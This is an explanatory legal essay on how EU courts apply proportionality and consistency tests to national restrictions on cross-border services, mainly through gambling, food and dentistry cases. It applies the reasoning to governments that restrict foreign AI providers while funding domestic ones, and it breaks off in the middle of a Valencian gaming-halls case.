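# Can a government limit foreign AI while promoting its own? Proportionality and consistency tests for national AI restrictions

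## What does EU law ask of a state that restricts a service from abroad?

In the European Union's single market, a company that operates lawfully in one of the 27 member states may in principle sell to customers in all the others. A government that wants to prevent this, or make it harder, has to justify the restriction in court. Judges ask whether the measure is proportionate, meaning that it serves its aim and goes no further than the aim requires, and whether it is consistent, meaning that the government pursues the same aim in its other policies. They developed these tests in disputes over whisky, vitamins, gravel and betting. Governments now restrict AI services too, often on safety grounds, and some also fund domestic AI companies. No known judgment applies the tests to a government that does both, so applying them in that situation means arguing by analogy from the older cases.

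### Three freedoms

The rules are in the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), one of the EU's two founding treaties. Article 34 covers goods and prohibits import quotas between member states, along with "all measures having equivalent effect". Article 49 covers establishment, which means that a person or company from one state does business in another on a lasting basis, for instance through a branch or subsidiary. Article 56 covers services that a provider in one state supplies to customers in another without being established there. A chatbot that a company in Paris runs for users in Madrid most naturally falls under Article 56.

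That article protects only nationals of member states who are established in a different member state from their customer, according to the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2012), published by EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. EU legislators may extend the protection to nationals of other countries, but only to those established within the Union, and these limits matter a good deal for AI. By contrast, a product from outside the EU that has cleared customs in one member state moves between member states on the same terms as a European one, as the European Commission, the EU's executive, explains in its *Guide on Articles 34-36 of the Treaty* (2021).

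Where the EU has set exhaustive common rules on a matter (harmonisation), judges also measure national law against those rules instead of the Treaty freedoms. The test for a national AI restriction therefore depends heavily on how much the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, covers. Online services have their own directive, under which a provider generally answers to the law of its home state and other states may intervene only on listed grounds. In June 2026 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applied that directive to French age checks on pornographic websites. According to Digital Watch's *EU court clarifies age verification rules for pornographic websites*, the court accepted that protecting minors in this way may count as a public policy objective.

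### What counts as a restriction

Nearly anything that hinders trade between member states counts as a restriction under EU law. The standard definition for goods comes from *Dassonville*, a 1974 case described in the textbook chapter *General Definition of a Measure Equivalent to a Quantitative Restriction*. A trader bought Scotch whisky in France but could not lawfully sell it in Belgium, because Belgian law required a certificate that importers typically removed before the bottles reached French shops. The Court held that Article 34 covers any trading rule "capable of hindering, directly or indirectly, actually or potentially" trade between member states.

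The test for the other freedoms is about as wide. In *European Commission v Hungary* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union repeated that a restriction on establishment is any measure that prohibits it, impedes it or makes it less attractive. The measure need not discriminate. A rule that treats everybody alike can still burden a foreign provider more, because it has already complied with one set of rules at home and must now comply with a second. The law firm De Bandt reports that in *BONVER WIN*, a Czech dispute, the Court refused to set a minimum number of foreign customers below which Article 56 would not apply.

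A measure can count as a restriction without having legal force. The Commission's guide cites the *Buy Irish* case of 1982, in which the Irish government had backed a campaign to get shoppers to choose Irish products. So a state can restrict foreign products by promoting its own.

Because EU law defines a restriction so broadly, a government rarely wins by arguing that its measure is not one. Snell (2022), in *General Principles in Free Movement Law*, observes that the Court usually finds a restriction, usually accepts that some justification exists in theory, and then decides the case on proportionality, often against the state.

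### The order of questions

Snell describes three stages (restriction, justification, proportionality), and so does Mulder (2018), in *Unity and Diversity in the European Union's Internal Market Case Law*. Unpacked, they come to six questions:

1. Does the measure restrict one of the freedoms?
2. Does it discriminate against providers from other member states, openly or in effect?
3. Does it pursue a legitimate public aim?
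4. Is it suitable, in that it really helps to reach the aim?
5. Does the state pursue that aim consistently?
6. Is it necessary, or would something milder work as well?

The state carries the burden of proof on the aim and on everything after it.

Most of these requirements come from *Gebhard v Consiglio dell'Ordine degli Avvocati e Procuratori di Milano*, a 1995 judgment about a German lawyer who had set up practice in Milan. The Court held that a national measure which hinders a Treaty freedom, or makes it less attractive to exercise, must meet four conditions. It must be applied without discrimination, be justified by "imperative requirements in the general interest", be suitable for securing its objective, and go no further than necessary to achieve it.

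The Court treats consistency as part of suitability, although *Gebhard* does not list it as a separate condition. Under the Court's current wording, a measure must be suitable for securing its aim "in a consistent and systematic manner". The phrase became established through gambling cases, above all *Gambelli* (2003), where the Court held that a state that encourages its citizens to bet cannot justify barring a foreign bookmaker by the need to reduce betting.

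Article 36 lists the permitted reasons for restricting trade in goods and forbids arbitrary discrimination and disguised restrictions on trade, but it does not mention proportionality. Snell points out that the Court could have intervened only against bad faith in areas such as public security and public health. It chose instead to examine every measure for proportionality, and he counts that among the most important decisions in the making of the internal market.

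### Which aims count

Whether a rule discriminates is an early question because the answer determines which reasons a government may offer for it. If a rule openly treats foreign providers worse, the classic position is that only the exceptions written into the Treaty can justify it. For goods, Article 36 lists public morality, public policy, public security, the protection of health and life, national treasures, and industrial and commercial property. Article 52, on establishment, has a shorter list. It allows special treatment of foreign nationals on grounds of public policy, public security or public health, and Article 62 applies the same grounds to services.

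A rule that does not openly distinguish between domestic and foreign services can be justified on many more grounds, which judges have developed since *Cassis de Dijon* (1979). The Court now calls these grounds "overriding reasons in the public interest". They include consumer protection, environmental protection, road safety, the fight against crime and press diversity, and judges can add more.

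The Commission's guide acknowledges that this distinction matters less than it used to, and reports the view that it is artificial. Even so, a government that named one foreign AI company in a safety rule would be unwise to rely on the long list. Under the short list, the Court requires a "genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society".

Neither list includes purely economic aims, which cannot justify a restriction. The January 2026 judgment against Hungary shows how this rule applies when a government favours its own firms without saying so. A 2021 decree set reference prices for sand, gravel and cement, always below the market price, and charged certain producers 90% of what they earned above those prices. The charge fell on firms whose 2019 turnover had reached three billion forints, about €7.7 million. Of 340 firms in the sector, four had to pay,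 and companies from other member states owned three of those. Because the decree looked only at 2019, the list of firms charged could never change, and a Hungarian rival that later grew past the threshold would still pay nothing.

The Court called this indirect discrimination but still considered the wider public-interest reasons, so it seems that a state that discriminates indirectly can still rely on them. Hungary had argued, among other things, that it was reviving the economy and protecting the national economy and its main sectors. The Court replied that promoting the national economy cannot justify a restriction. It also rejected Hungary's other arguments, because a secure supply of gravel is not a fundamental interest of society and Hungary had offered no proof of a shortage.

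An economic measure can still stand if it serves a public aim that is not itself economic. In *Campus Oil* (1984), Ireland required petrol importers to buy up to 35% of what they needed from a national company, at prices the government fixed. The measure was protectionist, but the Court allowed it on grounds of public security because it kept open a refinery that the country would need in a crisis. A restriction that helps a home company, such as a state-backed AI developer, is therefore not automatically unlawful, but the government cannot justify it by the company's prosperity.

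A restriction with a legitimate aim can still breach EU law. A Hungarian law kept from minors any content that promotes or portrays homosexuality or gender reassignment, and the government defended it as child protection. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest April 2026* (2026), the aim was legitimate, but the law discriminated directly on grounds of sex and sexual orientation, contrary to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which was enough to make it unlawful.

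### How strict may a state be?

Where no common EU rules govern the matter, a state can be more or less as strict as it likes. Each state chooses its level of protection, meaning how much risk it will tolerate, and the Court gives the widest latitude in sensitive areas such as health, public morality and public order. A company cannot defeat a restriction by showing that another state allows what this one forbids because, according to the Commission's guide, a difference between two states' systems has no bearing on whether either is necessary and proportionate. Judges compare the measure with the aims and level of protection of the state that adopted it.

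In a gambling case from April 2026, two companies with Maltese licences had offered online games of chance to a consumer whose home state prohibited such games. The Court of Justice of the European Union stated in its press release *Online games of chance* (2026) that EU law does not prevent a member state from prohibiting these services even though other member states authorise them. The consumer could also sue to recover lost stakes.

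Many scholars think the arrangement still favours the market, because a government must justify almost any social policy that affects trade, while the trader has to justify nothing. Mulder describes this criticism but only partly accepts it. On his reading, states can still choose their level of protection and, largely, how to achieve it, provided that their system is transparent, systematic and internally coherent. But he worries that market-friendly policies may be easier to explain in those terms, so that requiring coherence ends up shaping the substance of policy.

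A government may therefore be far more cautious about AI than its neighbours are, but it risks breaching EU law if it is more cautious about a foreign provider than about a domestic one.

### Who gives the verdict?

A national court usually decides these cases. A company can rely on the Treaty freedoms directly before the courts of a member state, and if the judges are unsure what EU law means, they can put questions to the Court of Justice. The Court answers with its interpretation in a preliminary ruling, which the national court then applies to the facts. Mondaq's *CJEU Rules Member States Can Restrict Cross Border Online Gambling* explains that in the gambling dispute just described, a Maltese court asked the questions and the law under scrutiny was German.

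The division of labour between the Court of Justice and national courts can change the result. When whisky producers challenged Scotland's minimum price per unit of alcohol, the Court of Justice suggested in 2015 that higher excise duties might protect health with less harm to trade. But it left the decision to the national court that had referred the case, based on the evidence available when that court ruled. The UK Supreme Court upheld the minimum price in 2017. A preliminary ruling that seems to go against a state may therefore not settle the case, so the later national judgment is worth checking.

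When the Commission sues a member state, as it did over the Hungarian mining fee, the Court of Justice itself decides the case.

### Vitamins in Denmark

A food case that the Commission won against Denmark in 2003 is relevant to nearly all the questions. Other member states allowed the sale of foods with added vitamins and minerals, but Denmark let them in only if the added nutrients met a need in its population.

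Denmark's test was plainly a restriction, because a breakfast cereal on sale in another country could not be sold in Denmark. It did not discriminate on its face, because it was based on nutrients and not on where the cereal came from. Its aim, public health, is listed in Article 36, and keeping out surplus vitamins is at least a suitable way to stop people taking too many. Denmark lost on necessity. A state may act before science has settled how serious a danger is, but it must first assess the risk in detail. A purely hypothetical risk is not enough, and the fact that nobody needs a cereal does not show that it is dangerous.

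Consistency was not a problem for Denmark. But if the same authorities had been paying for advertisements urging Danes to eat an enriched cereal made in Jutland, they would have had to explain why added vitamins were a hazard only in imported food.

A government now funds an AI company at home and, citing safety, limits what a foreign one may offer its citizens. Is it protecting them from a danger, or does it object to that danger only when the company is foreign?

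## How did the Court turn a state's own promotion against its restrictions?

The Court of Justice compared how governments acted at home and at the border well before it had a formula for doing so. In the early disputes, which were about sexual morals, the state had only tolerated at home what it turned away at the border. Twenty years later, in a criminal case from central Italy, the Court went further and held that a state's own encouragement of an activity could defeat its restrictions on that activity.

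### Morals at the border

Belgium refused to let two French citizens, Rezguia Adoui and Dominique Cornuaille, live there because they worked in bars that the authorities considered morally suspect. It relied on the Treaty's public policy exception, although it did not prohibit prostitution. In its preliminary ruling of 18 May 1982, *Joined Cases 115 and 116/81, Adoui v. Belgian State*, the Court held that a state may not expel a citizen of another member state, or refuse to let one in, because of conduct that it does nothing serious to combat among its own citizens. Since no state can expel its own nationals, the Court did not ask for identical treatment, but it expected real measures against the same conduct at home.

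Four years later, in *Conegate Ltd. v. H.M. Customs and Excise* (1986), the European Court of Justice applied the same reasoning to goods. Conegate, a British company, had imported inflatable dolls and other erotic articles from West Germany, and customs officers seized them under the Customs Consolidation Act 1876. According to the case's headnote, British law did not restrict the manufacture of such articles and only partly restricted their sale. The Court held that a state cannot ban an import on grounds of public morality if its own law allows people to make and sell the same thing.

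According to Hansard (1986), the record of Parliament, Lord Barnett asked in the House of Lords whether the country would now be flooded with dolls, and whether anything stopped British manufacturers from producing them, which he said was "at the heart of the problem". He also asked whether the government would change the law. It was free to do so, because a ban that also covered British manufacturers would have met the Court's objection. Instead, in July, Treasury minister Peter Brooke told the Commons that customs officers would from then on apply the import ban in line with domestic law, including to goods from outside the Community.

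In both cases the comparison was easy because the conduct or product was the same on both sides of the border. Neither government had encouraged it.

### A bookmaker in Liverpool

The European Court of Justice's *Gambelli* (2003) concerned a network of Italian betting agencies that worked for Stanley International Betting, a British bookmaker licensed by the City of Liverpool. A customer told the agency which football match he wanted to bet on and how much. The agency sent the bet to Liverpool over the internet, Stanley accepted it in real time, and the agency collected the stake and paid it into a foreign account. The agencies operated openly. They had registered with the chamber of commerce and held permits from the ministry of communications to transmit data.

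Italian law, however, reserved sports betting for the state and its licensees, above all the national Olympic committee, CONI. The Finance Law of December 2000, Law 388/2000, extended the criminal rules to anyone who collected or forwarded bets without a licence, including by telephone or data transfer. Prosecutors charged Piergiorgio Gambelli and 137 other people with organising clandestine betting. Police searched their homes, agencies and vehicles, and took a member of Stanley's board into custody. The Italian government confirmed to the Court of Justice that betting from home with a foreign bookmaker by credit card was also an offence.

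The defendants contested the seizure of their data centres before a court in Ascoli Piceno. The judges found from the preparatory papers that Parliament had tightened the law chiefly to protect the *Totoricevitori*, private Italian businesses that took bets. They could find no public policy concern in the amendments. They also said they could not ignore that Italy was treating foreign bookmakers severely while considerably expanding betting at home to raise tax revenue. They then asked the Court of Justice whether the Italian law was compatible with the Treaty.

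Nine governments, including Italy's, and the Commission submitted observations, and all of them cited three earlier judgments in which the Court had been lenient with national gambling laws. Portugal made an openly financial argument, warning that if bettors could use foreign operators, people in small countries would finance the social and sporting budgets of large ones. The Court dismissed that argument briefly, holding that a loss of tax revenue does not justify a restriction. States may use gambling profits for good causes, but only as a side benefit of a policy whose real purpose is to reduce gambling.

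The case is best known for paragraphs 67 to 69. In paragraph 67, the Court accepted that a state may restrict betting to protect consumers, prevent fraud or stop people squandering their money. But the restriction must be suitable for its aim, so it must "serve to limit betting activities in a consistent and systematic manner". Closing an agency that sends bets to Liverpool does not protect gamblers who can place the same bets with a CONI licensee across the street.

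In paragraph 68 the Court repeated what the judges in Ascoli Piceno had taken from the preparatory papers, that Italy was pursuing "a policy of substantially expanding betting and gaming at national level" to raise funds, while protecting CONI's licensees. The Court did not establish these facts itself.

Under paragraph 69, to the extent that the authorities "incite and encourage consumers" to gamble, to the benefit of the public purse, they "cannot invoke public order concerns" about the need to reduce opportunities for betting.

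That statement is narrower than its reputation suggests. It applies only "in so far as" the state really encourages betting, which somebody has to prove. It also concerns encouragement that brings the state money. The Court did not have to decide whether the same rule applies to a state that promotes an activity at a loss, which matters for a government that subsidises an AI company. Most importantly, the statement rules out only one justification, the wish to reduce betting. Italy could still argue that it was keeping criminals out of the business.

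The state's promotion of betting was also relevant to whether its restrictions were necessary. The Court told the Italian judges to consider whether it was disproportionate to punish people who bet from home with a foreign bookmaker, especially when licensed national bodies were encouraging them to bet. The Court also thought that the licensing rules, which in practice excluded companies listed on a stock exchange, might go further than fighting fraud required, since there were other ways to check such companies' accounts.

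### What Italy did next

In *Gambelli*, the Court held that the Italian betting law restricted two Treaty freedoms and that lost revenue could not justify the restriction. It set out the questions a judge must ask, but expressly left the national court to decide whether the law "actually serves the aims which might justify it". The Court therefore did not strike down the law, although accounts of the case often say it did.

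Italy's highest criminal court, the Court of Cassation, then upheld the law in 2004, even though it accepted that Italian policy had been expansionist. It found that the aim was to move betting into channels the police could monitor, and had never been to make Italians bet less, so enlarging the legal market was compatible with it.

The Court of Justice largely accepted the argument in *Placanica* (2007), a later case with similar facts. Referring back to that ruling in 2010, it said that a policy of "controlled expansion" can be consistent with the aim of drawing players away from illegal games. But *Placanica* also established that a state may not punish someone for lacking a licence that the state itself refused in breach of EU law, and Italy had refused licences to companies like Stanley in this way. The unfair licensing procedure therefore helped the agents' defence more than Italy's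 promotion of betting did.

### Riskier games in Germany

Germany's position looked stronger than Italy's. Most of its federal states, the Länder, ran a monopoly on sports betting and lotteries, which they justified by the need to prevent addiction, but private firms could offer bets on horse races, casino games and slot machines. Several shopkeepers in Hessen and Baden-Württemberg took sports bets for bookmakers in Austria, Malta, Britain and Gibraltar, and the authorities ordered them to stop or pay a €10,000 fine. The European Court of Justice heard their cases together in *Markus Stoß* (2010). On the same day its Grand Chamber, which hears the more important disputes, also decided *Carmen Media Group* (2010), about a Gibraltar firm that wanted to offer sports bets online in Schleswig-Holstein.

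The national judges had found the state's conduct odd given its concern about addiction. The monopoly holders advertised their lotteries intensively and stressed the good causes that the profits paid for. The number of casinos rose from 66 to 81 between 2000 and 2006. The state had also loosened its rules on slot machines, which the authorities' own explanatory report described as the most addictive form of gambling. From January 2006 a café could have three machines instead of two, and an arcade twelve instead of ten. The shortest permitted game fell from twelve seconds to five, and the maximum loss rose from €60 to €80.

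Schleswig-Holstein replied that none of this concerned sports betting. It argued that consistency must be judged sector by sector because the games are not comparable, and that a mistake in one sector cannot make the rules in another unlawful.

Earlier case law supported that. In *Schindler* (1994), the Court let Britain ban large lotteries while allowing football pools and bingo, because it considered them different games. In 2010 it again accepted that games differ in their stakes, their speed and their effect on players. A state may therefore put one game under a monopoly and license private firms to offer another, and that difference does not show inconsistency.

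But the Court accepted that policy towards one game can sometimes affect the justification for restricting another. If a state restricts a game to prevent addiction while expanding the supply of more addictive games, that aim can "no longer be effectively pursued" through the monopoly, because a gambler who moves from a foreign bookmaker to an arcade is no safer from addiction. The Court read paragraph 69 of *Gambelli* the same way, noting that Italy's encouragement of lotteries and other games had counted against restrictions on betting alone.

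A state's restrictions can therefore be inconsistent because of how it treats another product, provided that product carries a higher risk of the same harm. This can be so even when different authorities regulate the two products. In Germany, casinos and sports betting were partly a matter for the Länder and slot machines for the federal government, and Schleswig-Holstein could not control federal policy. The European Court of Justice held that a member state may divide its powers as it likes but cannot use the division as an excuse, and that its authorities must coordinate as far as EU law requires.

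The European Court of Justice allowed the monopoly holder to advertise, because consumers will not leave illegal games for a legal alternative they have not heard of. The advertising must be "measured and strictly limited" to what is needed to steer consumers towards the authorised offer. It may not trivialise gambling, give it a good image because the proceeds go to charity, or tempt people with glowing pictures of large winnings.

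The two rulings differ slightly, although people tend to cite them together. In *Markus Stoß* the Court described a national judge who finds advertising that goes beyond channelling, together with private operators in other games and an expansion of riskier games. In *Carmen Media* it left out the advertising and still reached the same answer. It seems, then, that a state can lose without advertising if it expands riskier games. In *Markus Stoß* the Court also wrote of authorities "conducting or tolerating" such expansion, which brings the test back close to the tolerance that had counted against Belgium and Britain.

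### How the German monopoly ended

The heading of the Court's press release on these judgments said that the German monopoly "does not pursue the objective of combating the dangers of gambling" consistently. The release itself, the European Court of Justice's *The public monopoly of the organisation of sporting bets and lotteries* (2010), is nearly as blunt, saying the German courts were "right" to think so. Lawyers' newsletters went further, including Mondaq's *Court of Justice of the EU strikes down German public gambling monopoly* (2010).

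The judgments are more careful than the press office's version. The Court wrote that, on the findings before them, the national judges "may legitimately be led to consider" that the monopoly is unsuitable for its aim. It approved that reasoning but made no findings of its own on casinos or advertisements, so the German judges could in principle have taken more evidence and reached the opposite conclusion. But they had referred the questions because they already doubted the monopoly, and the Court had told them that their doubts were sound, so the press office's version was a fair guide to the likely outcome.

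In a third judgment that day, *Winner Wetten*, the Court held that a state may not keep applying an unlawful monopoly for a transitional period while it drafts better rules, which left the Länder little time to act.

In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court had ruled against Bavaria's betting monopoly because the state had shut out private firms without any framework that would effectively reduce the passion for gambling. The Länder responded with a stricter treaty, in force from 2008, which was meant to satisfy both the constitution and EU law, according to a German university's case note, Borders in Motion's *Glücksspiel*. The Court of Justice reviewed this treaty in *Carmen Media*.

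According to Mondaq's article, Germany could now either open the market, or keep the monopoly while cutting back the advertising and getting tougher on casinos and slot machines. It mostly opened the market. From 2012 a revised treaty provided for up to twenty private licences for sports betting, as an experiment, while the Länder kept their lotteries. A new treaty in 2021 allowed online slot machines under licence. The consistency test did not force Germany to become stricter about slot machines, because it only requires a state to bring its policies into line, whether by tightening or loosening them.

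### Dentists

Nothing in this reasoning is peculiar to gambling, and two cases about dentists show how it works where nobody is advertising anything.

Hartlauer, a company established in Germany, applied to open dental clinics in Vienna and in Wels, in Upper Austria. Austrian law allowed a new clinic only if there was a need for one. Vienna refused in 2001 after an expert found that the city had enough dentists, with one for every 2,207 inhabitants. Upper Austria refused in 2006. Austria defended the rule as a way to balance care across the country and protect the finances of the health insurance system. The Court did not object to either aim, or to planning as such.

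Austria required permission to open a new dental clinic but not a group practice, whatever its size. In *Hartlauer* (2009), the European Court of Justice found that the two could have similar premises and equipment and generally offered the same treatment, and that patients often would not notice which one they were in. They could also employ about as many dentists, so a new group practice could affect existing dentists and the insurance budget in the same way as a new clinic. Austria did not explain why it treated them differently, so the Court held that the law did not pursue its aims consistently.

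Here the Court stated the test without reference to betting, in a sentence it has repeated ever since. A national law is appropriate only if it "genuinely reflects a concern to attain" its objective in a consistent and systematic manner. Austria's law failed this test because of an unexplained exemption, even though the Court had no evidence that Austria was favouring its own dentists and the parties agreed that the law did not discriminate by nationality.

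The Court also objected that the authorities had too much discretion. In Upper Austria, they assessed the need for the clinic by asking local dentists, who would be its competitors.

This time the Court left the national judges little to do. It answered, in the official text, that the Treaty precludes such a law. Of these cases, this one comes closest to a law being "struck down", but the Court cannot annul a national statute on a preliminary ruling. The statute stays on the books, and national judges and officials must not apply it.

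The other dentist was Domnica Petersen, who had treated patients in Germany's public insurance scheme since 1974. The scheme dropped her when she turned 68 in 2007, as the law required, although dentists outside the scheme could work at any age. She sued under the EU directive against age discrimination, not free movement law, but in *Domnica Petersen v Berufungsausschuss für Zahnärzte für den Bezirk Westfalen-Lippe* (2010) the European Court of Justice still applied the sentence from *Hartlauer*.

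What makes the case so instructive is that nobody was sure what the age limit was for. Germany's Constitutional Court thought that it protected patients from dentists past their best. The Federal Social Court thought that it shared out jobs between the generations, and the government told the Court of Justice that it mainly kept public health spending down. The Court worked through each aim in turn:

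| Supposed aim | Does it matter that private dentists have no age limit? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Protect patients from declining skill | Yes, because private patients get no protection | Inconsistent |
| Control public health spending | No, because private treatment is outside the public budget | May stand |
| Make room for younger dentists | No, because private practice takes no jobs in the scheme | May stand, if there are too many dentists in the scheme or a risk of it |

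The age limit and its exemption are the same in every row, and the national court had to determine which aim was the real one. *Petersen* explains what happened in Italy, where the law survived its first examination once a court had redescribed its purpose. A government's choice of aim can settle whether its law is consistent before anyone examines its conduct, and a well-advised government will choose with that in mind. As a safeguard, judges are supposed to look for the actual aim in parliamentary papers and the law's context, although in *Petersen* the Court was willing to consider an aim that the legislature had apparently never had in mind.

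The Court accepted the age limit's other exceptions. Older dentists could stand in for colleagues who were ill, or work in regions that were short of dentists, and neither exception undermined any of the aims. A concession for people who had joined the scheme late, many of them from the former East Germany, covered a defined group and would lapse within twenty years. The exemption the Court objected to could apply to every dentist in the country and had no end date. Ms Petersen's case changed little for later dentists because, as agediscrimination.info's *Petersen v Berufungsausschuss für Zahnärzte für den Bezirk Westfalen-Lippe* notes, Germany was already abolishing the limit.

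### Consistency or coherence?

Lawyers use "consistency" and "coherence" almost interchangeably for this test, but Mathisen (2010) distinguishes them in *Consistency and Coherence as Conditions for Justification of Member State Measures*. A measure is consistent if the state allows nothing to counteract the aim that the measure supposedly pursues. It is coherent if one can understand it as a means to that aim.

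Most of the cases above are about consistency in this sense. A monopoly on sports betting makes sense as a way to limit addiction, but the casinos and slot machines worked against it. The Austrian law also has a coherence problem, since it is hard to see why someone planning dental care would count clinics and ignore group practices.

The Court and its translators do not keep consistency (the absence of contradiction) separate from coherence (parts that fit together). Harbo (2017), in *The Criterion of “Consistent and Systematic Manner” in Free Movement Law*, points out that the German and Danish texts use words closer to coherence than to consistency. A German judge who reads that betting must be limited *in kohärenter Weise* may well expect a better-ordered system than an English reader would.

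Whether the test is new is disputed. Mathisen thinks it is not, because the Court has always asked whether a measure is suitable for its aim, and a measure that the state itself undermines is not suitable. The phrase became common in the 2000s, but the requirement is older. *Conegate* supports this view, and so does *Zenatti* (1999), an earlier Italian betting case in which the Court insisted that restrictions reflect a real concern to reduce gambling.

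Harbo considers proportionality so open-ended that one may doubt whether it is law or merely judicial discretion, and asks whether the new formula has made it any more disciplined. The formula seems to help, because a judge can check the number of casinos, the length of a slot-machine game and the content of an advertisement, whereas the word "necessary" leads a judge to imagine better policies. But judges still have discretion to decide which products are comparable, how large an exemption may be and what the state's aim really was, and *Petersen* shows how much can depend on how they identify that aim.

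Mathisen seems to be right about where the consistency test belongs but to understate how much it has changed. Britain's bingo halls did not threaten the legality of its lottery ban in 1994, but by 2010 Germany's casinos could threaten that of its sports-betting monopoly. That result is hard to find in the older cases, which compared like with like. Still, the Court has never treated consistency as an absolute requirement. Mathisen concludes that courts will often have to accept some inconsistency, and that consistency can help a government by making even a quite severe restriction easier to defend.

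## When may a state promote an activity and still restrict it?

Finland once reserved slot machines for a single public body and prosecuted anyone else who ran them. The state was offering a service that it barred foreign companies from providing, much as Italy did with betting in *Gambelli*. Yet the Court of Justice upheld the Finnish system in 1999, four years before *Gambelli*, and has never reversed that position.

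*Läärä, CMS and TAS v District Prosecutor and Finnish State* (1999) arose after Cotswold Microsystems, an English company, placed its gambling machines in Finland through a local firm. Prosecutors charged the firm's chairman, Markku Läärä, with running them without a licence. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, Finland wanted to limit the profit anyone could make from people's desire to gamble. The Court reasoned that a state may allow a game within limits and still act in the public interest, because an exclusive licence keeps gambling where the authorities can supervise it, makes fraud less likely and sends the profits to good causes.

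A state is not inconsistent merely because it supplies something that it forbids others to supply. Italy went further by encouraging people to bet. Most of the later cases are about how much encouragement the Court will allow.

The EU Court of Justice first answered this question in *Placanica* (2007), where it accepted that a state may expand gambling in a controlled way to draw players away from illegal games. The Court accepted this argument only for the aim of keeping criminals out of betting, and said that enlarging the market contradicted the aim of getting Italians to bet less. People who use an illegal bookmaker will only switch to a legal one that they like, so legal operators have to be attractive as well as reliable, which may take a wide range of games, some advertising and new ways of selling. An Italian Senate inquiry had found that illegal betting was a considerable problem,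 so there were players to draw away from it.

### The Dutch lottery

The Netherlands wanted to use the same argument for an aim that Italy could not rely on, fighting addiction. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Ladbrokes Betting & Gaming Ltd v Stichting de Nationale Sporttotalisator* (2010), De Lotto, a non-profit foundation, held the Dutch licence for sports betting, the lottery and numbers games. Dutch law allowed one licensee for each type of game and banned interactive gambling on the internet. The British bookmaker Ladbrokes was taking bets from Dutch residents through its website and a freephone number, and De Lotto obtained a court order requiring it to block them. But De Lotto could launch new games and advertise them widely, and the Dutch Supreme Court asked whether that could be consistent with curbing addiction.

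The Court said that it could. *Placanica* had been about crime alone, but here the Court held that crime and addiction "must be considered together", since both concern consumer protection and public order. The law firm Crowell & Moring commented that the Court had gone "one step further" than before. The reasoning is rather thin, because a well-advertised legal lottery may well take customers from criminals but does little for addicts unless the illegal games are more addictive or their operators less careful. The Court partly conceded this, writing that protection from addiction is "in principle, difficult to reconcile" with a policy of new games and advertising.

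In 2010, the Court also restated *Gambelli* in milder terms. Under the 2003 judgment, a state that encouraged betting to benefit the public purse could not justify restrictions by the need to reduce betting. The 2010 wording rules out that defence for a state that encourages gambling "excessively" and "principally" to raise money, so that the money is the real reason for the restriction. A government can now advertise gambling a good deal before it fits that description.

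### What the state has to show

A state can use controlled expansion as a defence only if it has an illegal market to shrink. In *Ladbrokes* the Court held that new games and advertising are consistent with fighting addiction only if unlawful gambling is significant in scale and the state's measures aim to draw people away from it. The national judge must also ask whether expanding legal gambling could solve the problem. The Court required the same findings in *Dickinger and Ömer* (2011), where Austria had prosecuted the founders of an online gambling group whose Maltese companies offered casino games to Austrians.

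Austria's compliance with this requirement came into question again in *Pfleger* (2014), after officials seized unlicensed slot machines in Upper Austria. The tribunal hearing the appeals thought the authorities had not shown crime or addiction to be a serious problem, and suspected that they mainly wanted tax revenue. The Court replied that if the tribunal stood by that assessment, it would have to find the system incompatible with EU law. Austria's highest courts then reviewed the evidence themselves and upheld the law in 2016.

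A monopoly's advertising and new games must also be limited. The German cases of 2010 confined advertising to what is needed to steer people towards legal gambling. In *Dickinger and Ömer* the Court distinguished a restrained commercial policy, which seeks to capture or keep the existing market, from an expansionist one, which seeks to enlarge the whole market. This distinction is hard to apply to a single advertisement, because the same lottery poster reaches people about to use an illegal website and people who have never gambled. A judge learns more from whether more people are gambling overall and whether illegal operators are losing customers.

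In *Zeturf* (2011), a Maltese company that took online bets on French horse races challenged the monopoly of the PMU, the French horse-betting organisation. The Court held that if French law treated online and offline betting alike, judges had to look at the market for horse-race betting as a whole. France therefore could not defend the monopoly by pointing to a modest website if betting in shops and cafés was growing fast. The law firm CMS also concluded from the ruling that national judges would have to pay particular attention to the commercial policies of monopolies.

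The government must actually supervise the expansion. The Dutch government had some good evidence of this in *Ladbrokes*. De Lotto's 2004 licence required it to advertise sensibly and combat excessive gambling. In June of that year the justice minister told licensees to cut their advertising severely and draw up a code of conduct, which came into force in February 2006. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that these documents might show an intention to keep expansion limited, but it still told the Dutch judges to check, from how the market had developed, whether the authorities were effectively controlling the advertising and the new games.

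A restriction may raise revenue only as a side benefit, and *Berlington* (2015) shows how hard that can be to judge. In 2011 Hungary raised the monthly tax on slot machines in amusement arcades fivefold. In October 2012 it banned the machines outside casinos, with almost no notice and no compensation. The arcade owners sued the state for damages and said that Hungary had afterwards opened up online casino games and approved new casinos. The Court held that a restriction does not become unlawful because it also brings in tax, but that judges must assess all the circumstances to see whether the state was really fighting addiction and crime. It left the Hungarian court to decide that, and whether so sudden a ban respected legal certainty and the owners' property rights.

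A state that opens a type of gambling to licensed operators must also select them by criteria that are objective, non-discriminatory and known in advance. The Court restated this among the conditions for controlled expansion in a judgment of April 2026, which *El TJUE avala las restricciones nacionales al juego online* (Zunzunegui and Munemura, 2026) quotes at length. A state may therefore build up a legal market to compete with an illegal one, but it may not use the licences to decide which country's companies will profit.

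### Effects over time

In *Admiral Casinos & Entertainment* (2016), another Austrian case, the Court held that judges must consider a restriction's later effects as well as its original aim. It repeated this in *Online Games* (2017), where it described the review as dynamic and not static. A law that was justified when adopted can therefore become unjustified if the state's own operator starts to advertise aggressively years later.

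The main question in *Online Games* was procedural. Austrian administrative judges had to investigate the facts of gambling cases on their own initiative, and one court doubted that judges could do this and remain impartial. The Court allowed it, provided that the judge does not take over the authorities' job of proving that the restriction is justified. If the government fails to produce evidence, the judge must be able to hold that against it.

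### Gaming halls in Valencia

On 16 October 2025 the Court ruled in *Anesar-CV* on a law from the Spanish region of Valencia. The region required gaming halls to be at least 500 metres from one another and 850 metres from schools, and applied these distances to existing halls when they renewed their licences. It also stopped issuing new licences for five years and limited how long bars and restaurants could run slot machines. A trade association and many gambling companies sued. The Valencian High Court asked whether the distances were necessary when the region already kept minors out of the halls and banned most gambling advertising.

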